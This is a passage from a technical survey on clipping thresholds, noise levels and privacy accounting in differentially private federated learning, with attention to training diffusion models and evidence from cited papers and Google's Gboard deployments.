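Error feedback removes the bias by sending later what clipping cut off earlier. In the version of Khirirat and colleagues, each client i keeps a memory v_i, which is an estimate of its own gradient g_i. In every round it does the following:

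- It computes the difference g_i − v_i and clips it to length C.
- It sends the clipped difference to the server.
- It adds the same clipped difference to v_i.

The server keeps the average of all the memories and uses it as the gradient. Suppose x stays at 3 in the example with gradients 3, 3 and −6, and all memories start at zero. With C = 1, the memories are 1, 1 and −1 after one round and 3, 3 and −3 after three rounds. After six rounds they are 3, 3 and −6, and their average is zero, which is the correct gradient at the joint optimum.

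In real training, x moves while the memories catch up. Khirirat and colleagues prove that the squared gradient still falls in proportion to 1/K after K rounds, the same rate as without clipping. They assume that the losses are smooth and bounded below, but they don't assume any limit on gradient length or on differences between clients. For a client whose first gradient has length g, clipping stops after at most 2(g − C)/C + 1 rounds, which is 17 rounds when g = 9 and C = 1. For small C, the proof requires a step size proportional to C², so a small threshold still slows training even though error feedback corrects the shifted optimum.

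The proof also requires every client to compute its exact gradient from all its data, which is impractical for a diffusion model. Islamov and colleagues show that the method can fail with the random gradients of minibatch training. To address this, they have each client keep a running average of its past gradients, called momentum, and the server keep a second running average to smooth the privacy noise. Without privacy noise, the squared gradient then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(nT) after T rounds with n clients. Their proof assumes that the losses are smooth and that extreme gradient noise is rare, but it allows any differences between clients.

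The method's practical gains are less clear with privacy noise. On CIFAR-10 classifiers without noise, it was much more stable than ordinary clipping as C became smaller. On MNIST digits with noise, it slightly beat ordinary clipping for one small network and only matched it for another. Sampling a few clients per round also does not strengthen its formal privacy guarantee, because the memories accumulate private information.

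Islamov and colleagues analyse one gradient per round, whereas federated averaging usually involves many local steps. Shulgin and colleagues cover local steps and partial participation by replacing clipping with a smooth rescaling of each update. Their bound still contains error terms for poor initial memories, sampling and noise, and client differences. Their algorithm requires every client to train in every round, even if it sends nothing, which is unrealistic for phones that are often offline. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which reached about 70% accuracy at ε = 8.

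Error feedback is also a poor defence against poisoning. Khirirat and colleagues designed it for clients the server can trust. A malicious client can add up to C to its memory each round, so with C = 0.5 its contribution can reach length 8 after 16 rounds. Clipping then only delays the attacker, and limiting the memories too would bring back the bias.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

Adaptive methods change C during training, usually because honest updates get shorter while the privacy noise stays proportional to C. Many of these methods follow a quantile of the update lengths. The server chooses what share of updates should pass unclipped and raises or lowers C to match it. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median length from one round as the threshold for the next.

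A median threshold avoids the mismatch between long early updates and short late ones, but it can make the bias worse. In the example with preferred values 0, 0 and 9, the median gradient length near the majority's optimum is x. The server clips the third client's gradient to length x, which cancels only one of the other two gradients, so the model keeps moving until it reaches 0. The threshold C shrinks with the majority's updates, and the minority client eventually has no influence. With a fixed threshold of 1, the model stopped at 0.5.

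The lengths must also be measured before clipping, because the median of clipped lengths can never exceed the current C. A server that used that median could lower the threshold but never raise it. With secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual lengths, so clients would have to report them through a private count.

DP-LAC, the method of Mehmood and colleagues, uses a private count to find the first threshold. Each client trains once, clips its update to several candidate lengths, adds simulated noise, and checks which version comes closest to the loss of its unclipped model. It then votes for the nearest value on a public list that runs from 0.1 to 80. The server adds noise to the vote counts and picks the winner. After that, C follows the loss v on a public validation set:

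C_t = C_(t−1) · min(1, v_(t−1) / v_(t−2))

The authors compared several methods by fine-tuning a language model with 1.1 billion parameters across 1,000 clients. These are the accuracies on a sentiment task with two classes at a total ε of 4:

| Threshold | Default settings, starting at C = 8 | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Quantile-based | 62.1% | 55.3% |
| Decaying on a schedule | not reported | 52.7% |
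| DP-LAC | 84.4% | 78.1% |

In the default column, every method has the full privacy budget and DP-LAC runs without its vote. In the other column, the rival methods had only a third of the budget for training because tuning used the rest, while DP-LAC needed no tuning. The default column is the fairer guide for an operator who clips only to defend against poisoning, since that operator has no privacy budget to divide. The quantile method may also have done badly because its starting threshold was untuned.

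The vote was useful but imprecise. On a second language task at ε = 4, the vote produced an average threshold of 5.7, and accuracy was 62.5%. The best starting value, 2.0, gave 71.5%, and the model reached 83.2% without privacy protection.

The update rule lowers C whenever the validation loss falls but never raises it again, which could be a problem for diffusion models. If the loss alternates between 1.0 and 0.9, C falls by 10% every second round and drops to about a third of its starting value after 20 rounds. The loss of a diffusion model depends on randomly drawn noise and timesteps, so it can fluctuate even when the model doesn't change. Reusing the same draws for every validation would reduce this problem. Mehmood and colleagues tested the rule only on language models.

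Ranaweera, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Privacy-Utility Balance in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, adjust C by gradient descent on the model's loss plus a penalty proportional to C. They report higher accuracy than with fixed thresholds, but only on the image classifiers they tested. *PAC-DP* (2026) bases each client's threshold on that client's privacy budget.

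Clipping with a falling threshold can avoid bias if the clipped quantity shrinks too. *Smoothed Gradient Clipping and Error Feedback for Decentralized Optimization* (2023) combines decaying thresholds with error feedback, so it clips only the difference between a client's gradient and a running estimate of that gradient. This difference can approach zero even when clients' objectives differ and their raw gradients stay nonzero at the joint optimum.

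### Separate thresholds for each layer

Whole-update clipping shortens every layer by the same factor. If one layer's part of the update has length 6 and another's has length 0.6, a threshold of 3 roughly halves both. Clipping the two layers separately, with the threshold split equally between them, limits each to 3/√2, or about 2.1. The first layer then loses almost two thirds of its length while the second is unchanged, which changes the direction of the update.

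Setting each layer's threshold in proportion to its typical update length avoids this for a typical client. In the example, the thresholds would be about 2.99 and 0.30. They also stop an attacker from concentrating the full permitted length of 3 in the second layer, where honest clients' changes are small. The trial run should therefore record lengths by layer.

The recent evidence for layer-wise thresholds is weak support for using them in image generation. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) sets each layer's threshold in every round to the median length of that layer's per-example gradients. The test task was to learn y = x_1 + x_2 + 1 with a three-parameter model. Training took 2,270 rounds, compared with 2,436 for a fixed threshold, and R², the share of variance that the model explains, rose from 0.9666 to 0.9996. The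 privacy proof treats the thresholds as given, although each client computes them from private data without adding noise.

*DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices. It clips each matrix with a separate threshold and was tested only on language models. If clipping halves both matrices, their product shrinks to a quarter, so moderate clipping of each can remove most of the learned change. *DP-FedLoRA* proves that the added noise causes no bias on average, but the proof starts from clipped matrices and does not cover the bias from clipping.

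## Setting the noise level: model size against number of clients

The server adds noise to every weight separately, but the clipping threshold C limits the length of the whole update. A larger model therefore receives more total noise, while its largest possible update stays the same. The server divides the noise by the number of clients in the round, so having more clients reduces it. A diffusion model with tens of millions of weights, trained with five clients per round, therefore receives a lot of noise relative to the size of its update.

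### Noise and signal in one round

Each weight of the average update receives noise with standard deviation zC/n. In a model with d weights, the squared length of the noise is the sum of d squared draws, which is close to d(zC/n)² when d is large. The noise therefore has length

noise ≈ zC√d / n

The signal, the average of the clipped updates, is never longer than C, so the noise is at least z√d/n times as long.

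C cancels out of this ratio, and so does the server learning rate, which multiplies signal and noise equally. Lowering C improves the ratio only while honest updates are shorter than C, because then it reduces the noise without reducing the signal.

The CIFAR-10 diffusion model of Ho and colleagues has 35.7 million parameters, so √d is about 5,975. With z = 1, the ratio depends on the cohort as follows:

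| Clients per round | Noise as a multiple of the largest possible signal | Rounds until the largest possible total signal equals the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,195 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 60 | 3,570 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1 |

The ratio is worse for models that generate larger images. The 256 × 256 models of Ho and colleagues have at least 114 million parameters, which raises the ratio for 1,000 clients from 6 to about 11.

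### Accumulation over rounds

The last column of the table allows for the fact that noise partly cancels over time. Independent noise from T rounds adds up to a length of √T times one round's noise. Updates that always point the same way add up to TC. The two are equal when

TC = √T · zC√d / n, or T = z²d / n²

The federated diffusion model that reached an FID of 80.82 under clipping trained for 2,000 rounds with five clients. If the server had also added noise with a multiplier of z = 1, the total noise after those rounds would have been 27 times the largest possible total signal. For the two to be equal after 2,000 rounds, training would need about 134 clients at z = 1, or z = 0.037 with five clients.

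These figures assume that the full permitted length of each update is progress that the clients share. If only a tenth of it is, the required number of rounds is 100 times larger, so a cohort of 1,000 clients needs about 3,600 rounds instead of 36.

### Why length alone does not decide

Weak DP, which adds noise only to blunt poisoning, gives a first test of this argument. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, tested a defence that clips updates to a length of 1 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.0015. If added to every weight of the diffusion model, that noise would have a total length of 0.0015 × 5,975, or about 9. In a classifier with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of the ResNet-18 used in *DOPA*, its length would be about 5. If the server adds the noise to the classifier's average update, the noise is about five times as long as the update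 can be, since clipping limits the update's length to 1.

The classifier seems to have kept working anyway. Qin and colleagues do not give its accuracy under noise, but under one weak attack it chose the attacker's class for only 0.51% of the images with a trigger, compared with 0.76% without a defence. A model guessing at random among ten classes would have chosen that class about 10% of the time.

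All the runs started from a trained model, so they don't show that a classifier can learn from scratch under this noise. The paper also doesn't specify whether it adds the noise to the average of the ten updates or to their sum. If it adds the noise to the sum, the noise's length after averaging is only 0.5, and the result needs little explanation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that the noise tends to be much longer than the gradient in large models. Yet researchers have privately fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2 to perform well at ε between 2 and 6.

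### The curvature of the loss

Noise does damage only where the loss responds to it. Suppose the server adds an independent draw with standard deviation σ = zC/n to every weight. To first order, the draw is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so this effect averages to zero. The second-order effect remains:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ² · Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature over all the weights. In two models with a million weights each and σ = 0.01, the noise has length 10. The loss rises by 50 in a model where it has curvature 1 in every direction, but by only 0.005 in a model where it has curvature 1 in 100 directions and is flat in the rest.

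For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model with C = 1 and z = 1, σ is 0.2 with five clients and 0.001 with 1,000. If the trace were 10,000, an illustrative value, the estimated rise in loss would be 200 with five clients and 0.005 with 1,000. A diffusion model that always predicts zero noise has a loss of about 1 per pixel, so a rise of 200 means that the approximation no longer holds and the model is almost certainly useless.

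The operator can measure this effect without computing a Hessian by training a model on public data, adding noise of the planned size to a copy of its weights, and averaging the rise in loss over several draws. If the noise is small enough for the approximation to hold, twice the average rise divided by σ² estimates the trace of the Hessian. The test should cover early, middle and late checkpoints, because the curvature changes during training.

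Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, used this second-order estimate to work out how much noise slows DP-SGD. Their algebra carries over to a federated round if clipping leaves the direction of the average update nearly unchanged. With a server learning rate s, the expected fall in the loss is

progress ≈ s·a − ½s²(b + v), where v = (zC/n)² · Tr(H)

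Here a is the first-order gain from the average update, and b and v are the second-order loss increases from the update itself and from the noise. The best learning rate is a/(b + v), which gives progress of a²/(2(b + v)). Noise therefore slows training by a factor of (b + v)/b.

For example, if v is nine times b, a well-tuned run makes a tenth as much progress per round as it would without noise. But if the operator keeps the learning rate that was best without noise, a/b, the formula gives −4a²/b, and the loss rises in every round. A noisy run can diverge at one learning rate and improve slowly at another. Testing the claim that noise ruins federated diffusion training would therefore require a learning-rate search at a stated noise level, and the claim came with neither.

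Noise usually does more harm in training from scratch than in fine-tuning. Bu and colleagues tracked the trace while training an image classifier on CIFAR-100. When they started from random weights, the trace rose to a high value within five epochs and stayed there until about epoch 40, but it fell quickly when they fine-tuned a pretrained model. They also cite a result in which private training from scratch at ε = 8 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from above 95% to below 70%.

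Bu and colleagues found that per-example clipping without noise hardly slowed training. Their analysis assumes that all examples come from one distribution, so the result does not rule out the bias that clipping causes when client datasets differ.

### When high dimension does no harm

The standard worst-case bound for private training of convex models grows with √d. Li and colleagues show that d can drop out of the bound if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions. They define G_k as the largest gradient length that remains after removing the best k directions. G_0 is then the full gradient length. If G_k falls at least as fast as G_0/k^c for some c above ½, the excess loss is at most of the order

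G_0 · D · (√ln(1/δ) / (εN))^(2c/(1+2c))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and N is the number of training examples. With c = 1, the exponent is 2/3. The noise still pushes the weights far from the optimum in most directions, but the loss barely changes there.

The proof covers only convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Li and colleagues support the result with measurements from fine-tuning language models, in which a few principal components account for most of the gradient. A diffusion model trained from random weights may behave differently because it still has almost everything to learn.

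The same idea gives a rough correction to the noise-to-signal ratio. If only k directions matter, the noise in those directions has length zC√k/n, which exceeds the largest possible update when k is above n²/z². With z = 1, that limit is a million directions for 1,000 clients and 25 for five clients. An image generator is very unlikely to learn in only 25 directions, so the conclusion for five clients probably still holds.

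Over many rounds, training can also undo some of the noise. Suppose honest updates remove a tenth of the error in one weight each round, while the server keeps adding noise with standard deviation σ. The error's standard deviation settles at about 2.3σ, whereas without correction it would reach about 32σ after 1,000 rounds. Clipping limits this recovery because the norm of the average update can't exceed C, even when the accumulated error is large.

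### How z, rounds and sampling determine epsilon

So far z has been a free choice, as it is when the server adds noise only to defend against poisoning, but a privacy guarantee determines its value. Modern accounting methods measure the privacy loss of each round on a scale where the losses add up, then convert the total to ε and δ.

Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025), in *FED-DPROC*, use Rényi differential privacy, which measures the distance between the two training runs' output distributions at an order α greater than 1. For Gaussian noise and a client that takes part in every round, the loss per round is α/(2z²). After T rounds, the guarantee is

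ε = αT/(2z²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The formula holds for every α, so the accountant picks the one that gives the smallest ε. Writing ρ for T/(2z²), the result is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Google uses to report its privacy budgets. At δ = 0.00001, ρ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 7.8.

With five clients in every round, 2,000 rounds at z = 1 give ρ = 1,000 and an ε of about 1,200. The noise would be more than a thousand times as long as the signal and still provide no useful client-level guarantee. Reducing ρ to 1 requires z = √1,000, or about 32, which makes the noise in each round almost 38,000 times as long as the largest possible signal.

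Changing the number of rounds doesn't help. Since z must grow with √T to keep ρ fixed, T cancels out of the ratio of total noise to largest total signal:

z√d / (n√T) = √(d / 2ρ) / n

At ρ = 1, this is 845 for five clients and 4.2 for 1,000. Training for fewer rounds would allow less noise per round but give the model less time to learn.

Random sampling reduces the noise that the privacy guarantee requires, as long as nobody who sees the model knows which clients took part. When each round uses a small share of the N clients and z is well above 1, the required z is roughly proportional to (n/N)√T/ε. Substituting this into the ratio cancels the cohort size n and the number of rounds T, leaving a value proportional to √d/(εN). At a given privacy level, the ratio therefore depends mostly on the model size d and the total number of clients N.

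The noise multipliers in *POPri* (2025), which compares methods for learning from private client text, fit this rule and also show where it fails. The values of z below come from its settings for federated averaging, and the noise lengths are what those values would give for the 35.7-million-parameter diffusion model.

| Total clients | Clients per round | z at ε = 7 | Noise length | z at ε = 1 | Noise length |
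|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.35 | 20C | 19.3 | 115C |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 4.9C | 2.5 | 15C |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.35 | 2.0C | 19.3 | 12C |
| 133,000 | 1,000 | 0.475 | 2.8C | 1.05 | 6.3C |

At ε = 1, increasing the total from 1,000 to 10,000 clients with the same cohort reduces the noise by a factor of nearly eight. Using all 10,000 in every round then reduces it by only about another quarter and takes ten times the work. The rule holds less well once z is near or below 1. From 10,000 to 133,000 clients, a 13-fold increase, the noise at ε = 1 falls by a factor of only 2.4. At that point, enlarging the cohort is more worthwhile than adding clients. A diffusion model that needs more rounds than these language-model experiments would also need a larger z.

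*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) found the same pattern in centralised training. With ε and the number of passes through the data fixed, batch size hardly changed the training curves of small image classifiers, as long as the learning rate increased in proportion to batch size.

The value of ε can determine whether a model learns at all. In Mehmood and colleagues' sentiment task, accuracy with the default fixed threshold fell from 84.6% at ε = 8 to 55.8% at ε = 2, barely better than guessing.

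### Noise from the server or from each client

All the figures above assume that the server adds noise once, to the sum of the updates. Clients must trust it to do so and to keep their individual updates private. If they don't, each client can add noise with standard deviation zC to its own clipped update before sending it. The server then averages n independent draws of noise, so the noise on each weight has standard deviation zC/√n instead of zC/n.

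| | Noise length with 5 clients, z = 1 | Noise length with 1,000 clients, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Server adds noise to the sum | 1,195C | 6C |
| Each client adds full noise | 2,672C | 189C |

A larger cohort is therefore much less effective at reducing client noise than server noise. With 1,000 clients, the largest possible signal takes 35,700 rounds to match client noise, compared with 36 rounds for server noise. However, client noise keeps each client's update private even from the server.

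Distributed differential privacy avoids most of this extra noise. Each client adds noise with standard deviation zC/√n, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the noise has standard deviation zC. This is the same amount as when the server adds the noise, but the guarantee depends on enough clients adding their share. Secure aggregation also works on whole numbers, so clients must round their updates, which slightly increases the noise or weakens the guarantee.

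Papers are not always consistent about where the noise is added. In their introduction, Mehmood and colleagues add noise of standard deviation zC to each client's update, but in their algorithm they add it once to the sum. With a cohort of 1,000, implementing the introduction's version would add about 32 times too much noise.

For defence against poisoning, the server should add the noise itself, since a malicious client can simply leave out its share.

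The calculation is different when hospitals or other institutions protect individual records. In the method of Xia and colleagues, each client applies the clipping and noise of DP-SGD to its own batches before sending anything to the server. If the noise on the sum of a batch of B examples has standard deviation zC, where C is now the per-example threshold, its length after averaging over n clients is zC√d/(B√n). With five clients and z = 1, the length is 21C for batches of 128 and 0.65C for batches of 4,096. Five hospitals with many images can therefore get a far better ratio by protecting individual records than by hiding a whole hospital's participation. But larger batches use a larger share of each hospital's data per step, so they usually need a higher z for the same ε.

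### Language models trained across millions of phones

Generative models can converge under both clipping and noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google trained more than twenty language models on users' phones and put them into service in its keyboard app, Gboard. The models predict the next word or rank candidate words, and have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. Each training round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of z = 7.

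By the formula for one round, the noise was 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as the largest possible signal. For the British English next-word model, the team settled on C = 5, so the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.005. The total length of the noise was between 8 and 11, depending on the vocabulary size. Weak-DP noise of 0.0015 would be about as long in the much larger diffusion model.

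The models still performed well in tests with real users. In five European languages, their next-word accuracy was 7.7% to 12.5% higher than that of the simpler word-count models they replaced. In American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, they matched neural networks that Google had trained without differential privacy. For seven of the candidate-ranking models, ε was between 5.13 and 9.56 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, with each device as the unit of protection.

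The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, makes the noise accumulate more slowly than √T. It arranges sums of the updates in a binary tree and adds noise to each sum. The total after seven rounds, for example, combines the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains three noise draws instead of seven. After 1,023 rounds the total contains ten draws, and the accumulated noise is about 3.2 times as large as a single draw, compared with 32 times for independent noise. But each update affects several sums, which increases its privacy loss.

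DP-FTRL also works without random sampling, which Google could not guarantee because phones join only when they are charging and on a suitable network. Its privacy guarantee depends instead on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it takes part again. Google trained two Portuguese next-word models with the same cohort size and noise multiplier. The European model trained for 530 rounds on an estimated 830,000 phones, each of which could take part up to eight times, and its ρ was 1.86. The Brazilian model trained for 3,600 rounds on about 16.6 million phones, none of which took part more than three times, and its ρ was 0.45.

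Xu and colleagues also checked whether the ratio n/z predicts quality. Training with 500 phones and z = 0.54 gave similar final results to training with 6,500 phones and z = 7, and n/z is about 930 in both cases. The larger run had a much stronger privacy guarantee. This suggests that developers can plan a private run with little compute by finding the lowest acceptable n/z in a small simulation on public data, then increasing n and z in proportion until the guarantee is strong enough.

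*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that reduces the noise by scheduling participation more evenly. Phones upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs can read inside secure server hardware. The server trains the model and adds the noise inside that hardware. Outsiders can check which programs may run, so users don't have to trust the operator about this, although this kind of hardware has known security limitations.

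Because all the data are available before training starts, the system can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. This reduced the noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 from 9.54 to 5.16. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 matched the typing performance of the existing model, whose ρ was 0.641.

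These results show that some generative models can converge under clipping and noise, but they are weaker evidence about diffusion models. The Gboard models in the 2023 paper had less than a fifth as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, and most of them were pretrained on public text. Pretraining was not necessary in the British English test, but it reduced the training needed to reach a given accuracy by about 1,000 rounds.

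The number of clients differs more than the model size: Google used 1,300 times as many clients per round as the diffusion experiment that used five. To match the noise-to-signal ratio of the largest 2023 Gboard model at z = 7, a diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters would need about 15,000 clients per round. Each client would also have to train the model on its own device or upload its images in encrypted form, as in Google's newer system. Daly and colleagues had used that system only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

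## How diffusion models, GANs and autoencoders react

Slow training, a shifted optimum and a poor noise-to-signal ratio can affect any network, but each type of image generator also has weaknesses that come from its loss and the way it produces images. Much of the best evidence comes from training on pooled data with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient. These findings apply most directly to a federation whose clients run DP-SGD themselves, and they may not hold where the server clips whole client updates.

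### Random timesteps in diffusion training

A diffusion model draws a new timestep and new noise each time it trains on an image, so the same image can produce a short gradient at one training step and a long one in a different direction at the next. Ordinary training averages out this variation over a very large number of steps, but private training is limited to far fewer because each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

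Per-example clipping may also change how much the model learns from each timestep. Suppose gradients have length 4 at the timestep sampled for half the images in a batch, and length 1 at the timestep sampled for the other half. The long gradients make up 80% of the total length before clipping but only 50% after clipping to length 1. This resembles reweighting the timesteps in the loss. Such a change would hardly affect a network that could fit every timestep perfectly, but a small network has to compromise between timesteps. This explanation is plausible, but experiments that isolate it are hard to find.

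Clipping on the server largely avoids this problem. In Gan and colleagues' attack experiments, each client processed 10,000 images per round, so its update combined 10,000 random draws of timestep and noise. The server multiplies the whole update by one factor, which preserves the balance between timesteps. If their clipped run worked the same way, timestep variance probably doesn't explain its FID of 80.82.

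Models that generate images from a label or text prompt may have a further problem with unusual inputs. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero*, studied diffusion models that fill gaps in time series such as electricity use. They measured gradients separately for the layers that process the conditioning input, such as the observed history, and for the rest of the network. Typical gradient lengths were similar, but the conditioning layers had much more extreme values. Clipping shortens the whole gradient by one factor, so an extreme value in these few layers also reduces the example's contribution to updating the others.

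Huang and colleagues limited the size of the conditioning signal inside the network. This reduced the 99th percentile of gradient length by a factor of about 3.5 in the conditioning layers and 1.2 elsewhere, and it improved the forecasts of privately trained models at the same noise level. This is strong evidence that large conditioning signals lengthen gradients and harm private training in time-series models. Rare text prompts could do the same in an image generator, but these experiments did not include images.

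### Averaging noisy copies before clipping

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) provides the main controlled evidence on private diffusion training. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues trained diffusion models with DP-SGD, and most of their tests used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the most direct way to reduce memorisation in these models, though it lowers sample quality. The 2022 experiments used pooled data, and the privacy guarantee covered single images.

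Their main change to the training, noise multiplicity, addresses the random timesteps. For each image, the algorithm makes K noisy copies, each with its own noise level and draw. It averages their losses and computes one gradient for the image before clipping and adding the privacy noise. Each image still contributes at most the clipping bound C to the sum, so the privacy guarantee is the same for every K. Computation grows in proportion to K.

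Dockhorn and colleagues trained models with different values of K at ε = 1. They also trained a classifier on the generated digits and tested it on real ones:

| K | FID, MNIST | Classifier accuracy, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% | 61.1 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 |
| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 |

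On MNIST, the gains level off near K = 32. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain comes from the second copy.

Averaging an image's gradient over several draws of timestep and noise before clipping preserves more of its useful part, but the benefit is limited. Suppose the gradient has a useful part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a random part of length 4 that depends on the timestep and noise. The total length is √17, or about 4.1, so clipping at 1 leaves only 0.24 of the useful part. Averaging over K independent draws divides the random part by √K. With K = 32, the random part has length 0.71 and the total is 1.22, so clipping leaves 0.82 of the useful part. The privacy noise is the same in both cases. Increasing K further can raise the useful part to at most 1.

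To test this explanation, Dockhorn and colleagues proved that the variance of the loss falls as 1/K. They also measured the gradient for one digit 1,000 times at each K and found that its variance fell as K increased. These results and the FIDs make timestep variance the best-supported explanation of how DP-SGD harms diffusion models in particular.

Averaging gradients does not restore sample quality in every image generator. In *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model*, Shaikh, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) privately fine-tuned a generator that builds an image from coarse to fine by predicting tokens. It has no random timesteps to average over, so they averaged gradients over 128 altered views of each picture. At ε = 10, averaging improved FID only from 69.9 to 63.2 for one model and from 68.9 to 59.3 for a larger one. Without privacy, the same fine-tuning method had reached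 13.2 and 11.2. The difference from diffusion models might come from the missing timestep noise, but the small dataset of 1,020 flower photographs may matter more.

Noise multiplicity should help much less when the server does the clipping, because a client update already averages over thousands of timesteps. Extra copies would mainly add computing time on the clients.

### Configuration, model size and clipping threshold

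Dockhorn and colleagues also compared four standard configurations of a diffusion model. A configuration determines how the network's input and output are scaled, how often training draws each noise level, and how much weight each level has in the loss. These are the FIDs on MNIST:

| Configuration | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance preserving (VP) | 197 | 82.2 | 12.3 |
| Variance exploding (VE) | 171 | 165 | 88.6 |
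| v-prediction | 97.8 | 34.8 | 7.65 |
| EDM | 119 | 34.2 | 6.13 |

The configuration can matter as much as the privacy level. At ε = 1, VP scores more than twice as high as v-prediction or EDM. VP is the continuous-time counterpart of the original DDPM, the type of model used in the run that reached 80.82. That model may therefore have been unusually fragile, although the run probably used a different kind of clipping.

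The paper suggests that v-prediction does best at ε = 0.2 because it gives more weight to high noise levels, where a model learns the overall shape of an image. Shape is easy to learn in ordinary training but can be hard when the privacy noise is strong. Comparing v-prediction with EDM is a fair test of this idea because the two differ mainly in how often they draw each noise level, but the results support it only partly. A classifier trained on the generated MNIST images reached 84.4% accuracy with v-prediction and 49.2% with EDM. On Fashion-MNIST, v-prediction again gave better accuracy, 71.8% against 66.6%, but EDM had the better FID, 93.5 against 115.

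Dockhorn and colleagues report that smaller networks did better throughout, but they did not tabulate the comparison. Their MNIST model had only 1.75 million parameters and trained on batches of 4,096 images. At ε = 1 the noise multiplier was 18.3, so the noise on the averaged gradient was about 5.9 times the gradient's maximum possible length. In a network with 35.7 million parameters, it would have been 26.7 times that length. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, not linearly as they write. The paper also cites several studies in which larger private classifiers did better than smaller ones.

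The experiments used a clipping threshold C of 1. Raising C made the results much worse, and lowering it made little difference, as expected if most gradients were longer than 1. In that case, lowering C shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, which Adam cancels. Plain averaging on a server does not cancel it, so the result does not show that low thresholds are harmless there.

However, small networks limit sample quality. With 1.8 million parameters and ε = 10, the method reached an FID of 21.1 on CelebA faces at 32 × 32 pixels, but 97.7 on CIFAR-10, where the generated images contained no clear objects. A slightly larger network scored 78.3 on faces at 64 × 64. The FID on ImageNet at 32 × 32 was 61.3, although ImageNet is even more varied than CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that ImageNet's much larger number of images helped, because more data means less noise for the same privacy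 guarantee.

### Repeated sampling and averaged weights

A classifier runs its network once per image, but a diffusion model runs its network dozens or hundreds of times, and each step starts from the previous step's output. If damaged weights give every prediction a small error in the same direction, the errors can add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

Stochastic samplers, which add fresh noise during generation, may correct some of these errors. Dockhorn and colleagues compared three samplers on the same private MNIST models:

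| Sampler | FID, ε = 0.2 | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DDIM, 50 steps | 120 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Stochastic DDIM, 1,000 steps | 97.8 | 34.2 | 6.13 |
| Churn, a tunable stochastic sampler, 1,000 steps | 61.9 | 23.4 | 5.01 |

The paper attributes the improvement to stochastic sampling, but its default settings gave the stochastic samplers 20 times as many steps. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of sampler matters, but it does not separate the effect of stochastic sampling from that of the extra steps. It also does not measure how errors accumulate from step to step.

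The difference between deterministic and stochastic DDIM grew from about 5 FID points at ε = 10 to 22 at ε = 0.2. In a federated run, a fast sampler may therefore worsen FID more for a damaged model than for an undamaged one. Gan and colleagues sampled with 50-step DDIM, which could have widened the gap between their clipped and unclipped models somewhat, but differences of this size would not explain a gap of 75 points.

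Tuning the sampler for a better FID can also make the images less useful for training classifiers. At ε = 0.2, a classifier trained on a diffusion model's images reached 71.9% accuracy with the Churn sampler tuned for FID. With Churn tuned for accuracy, the same model had a worse FID of 104, but the classifier reached 86.3%. The authors suspect that the lower-FID settings reduced variety.

The exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights can help or hurt. After each step, the EMA becomes b times its old value plus 1 − b times the current weights. If training corrects a tenth of a weight's error each round, server noise with standard deviation σ leaves an error of about 2.3σ, and averaging with b = 0.999 reduces it to about 0.2σ. Dockhorn and colleagues used this value of b in all their models and cite evidence that averaging helps private classifiers, but they report no diffusion run without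 averaging.

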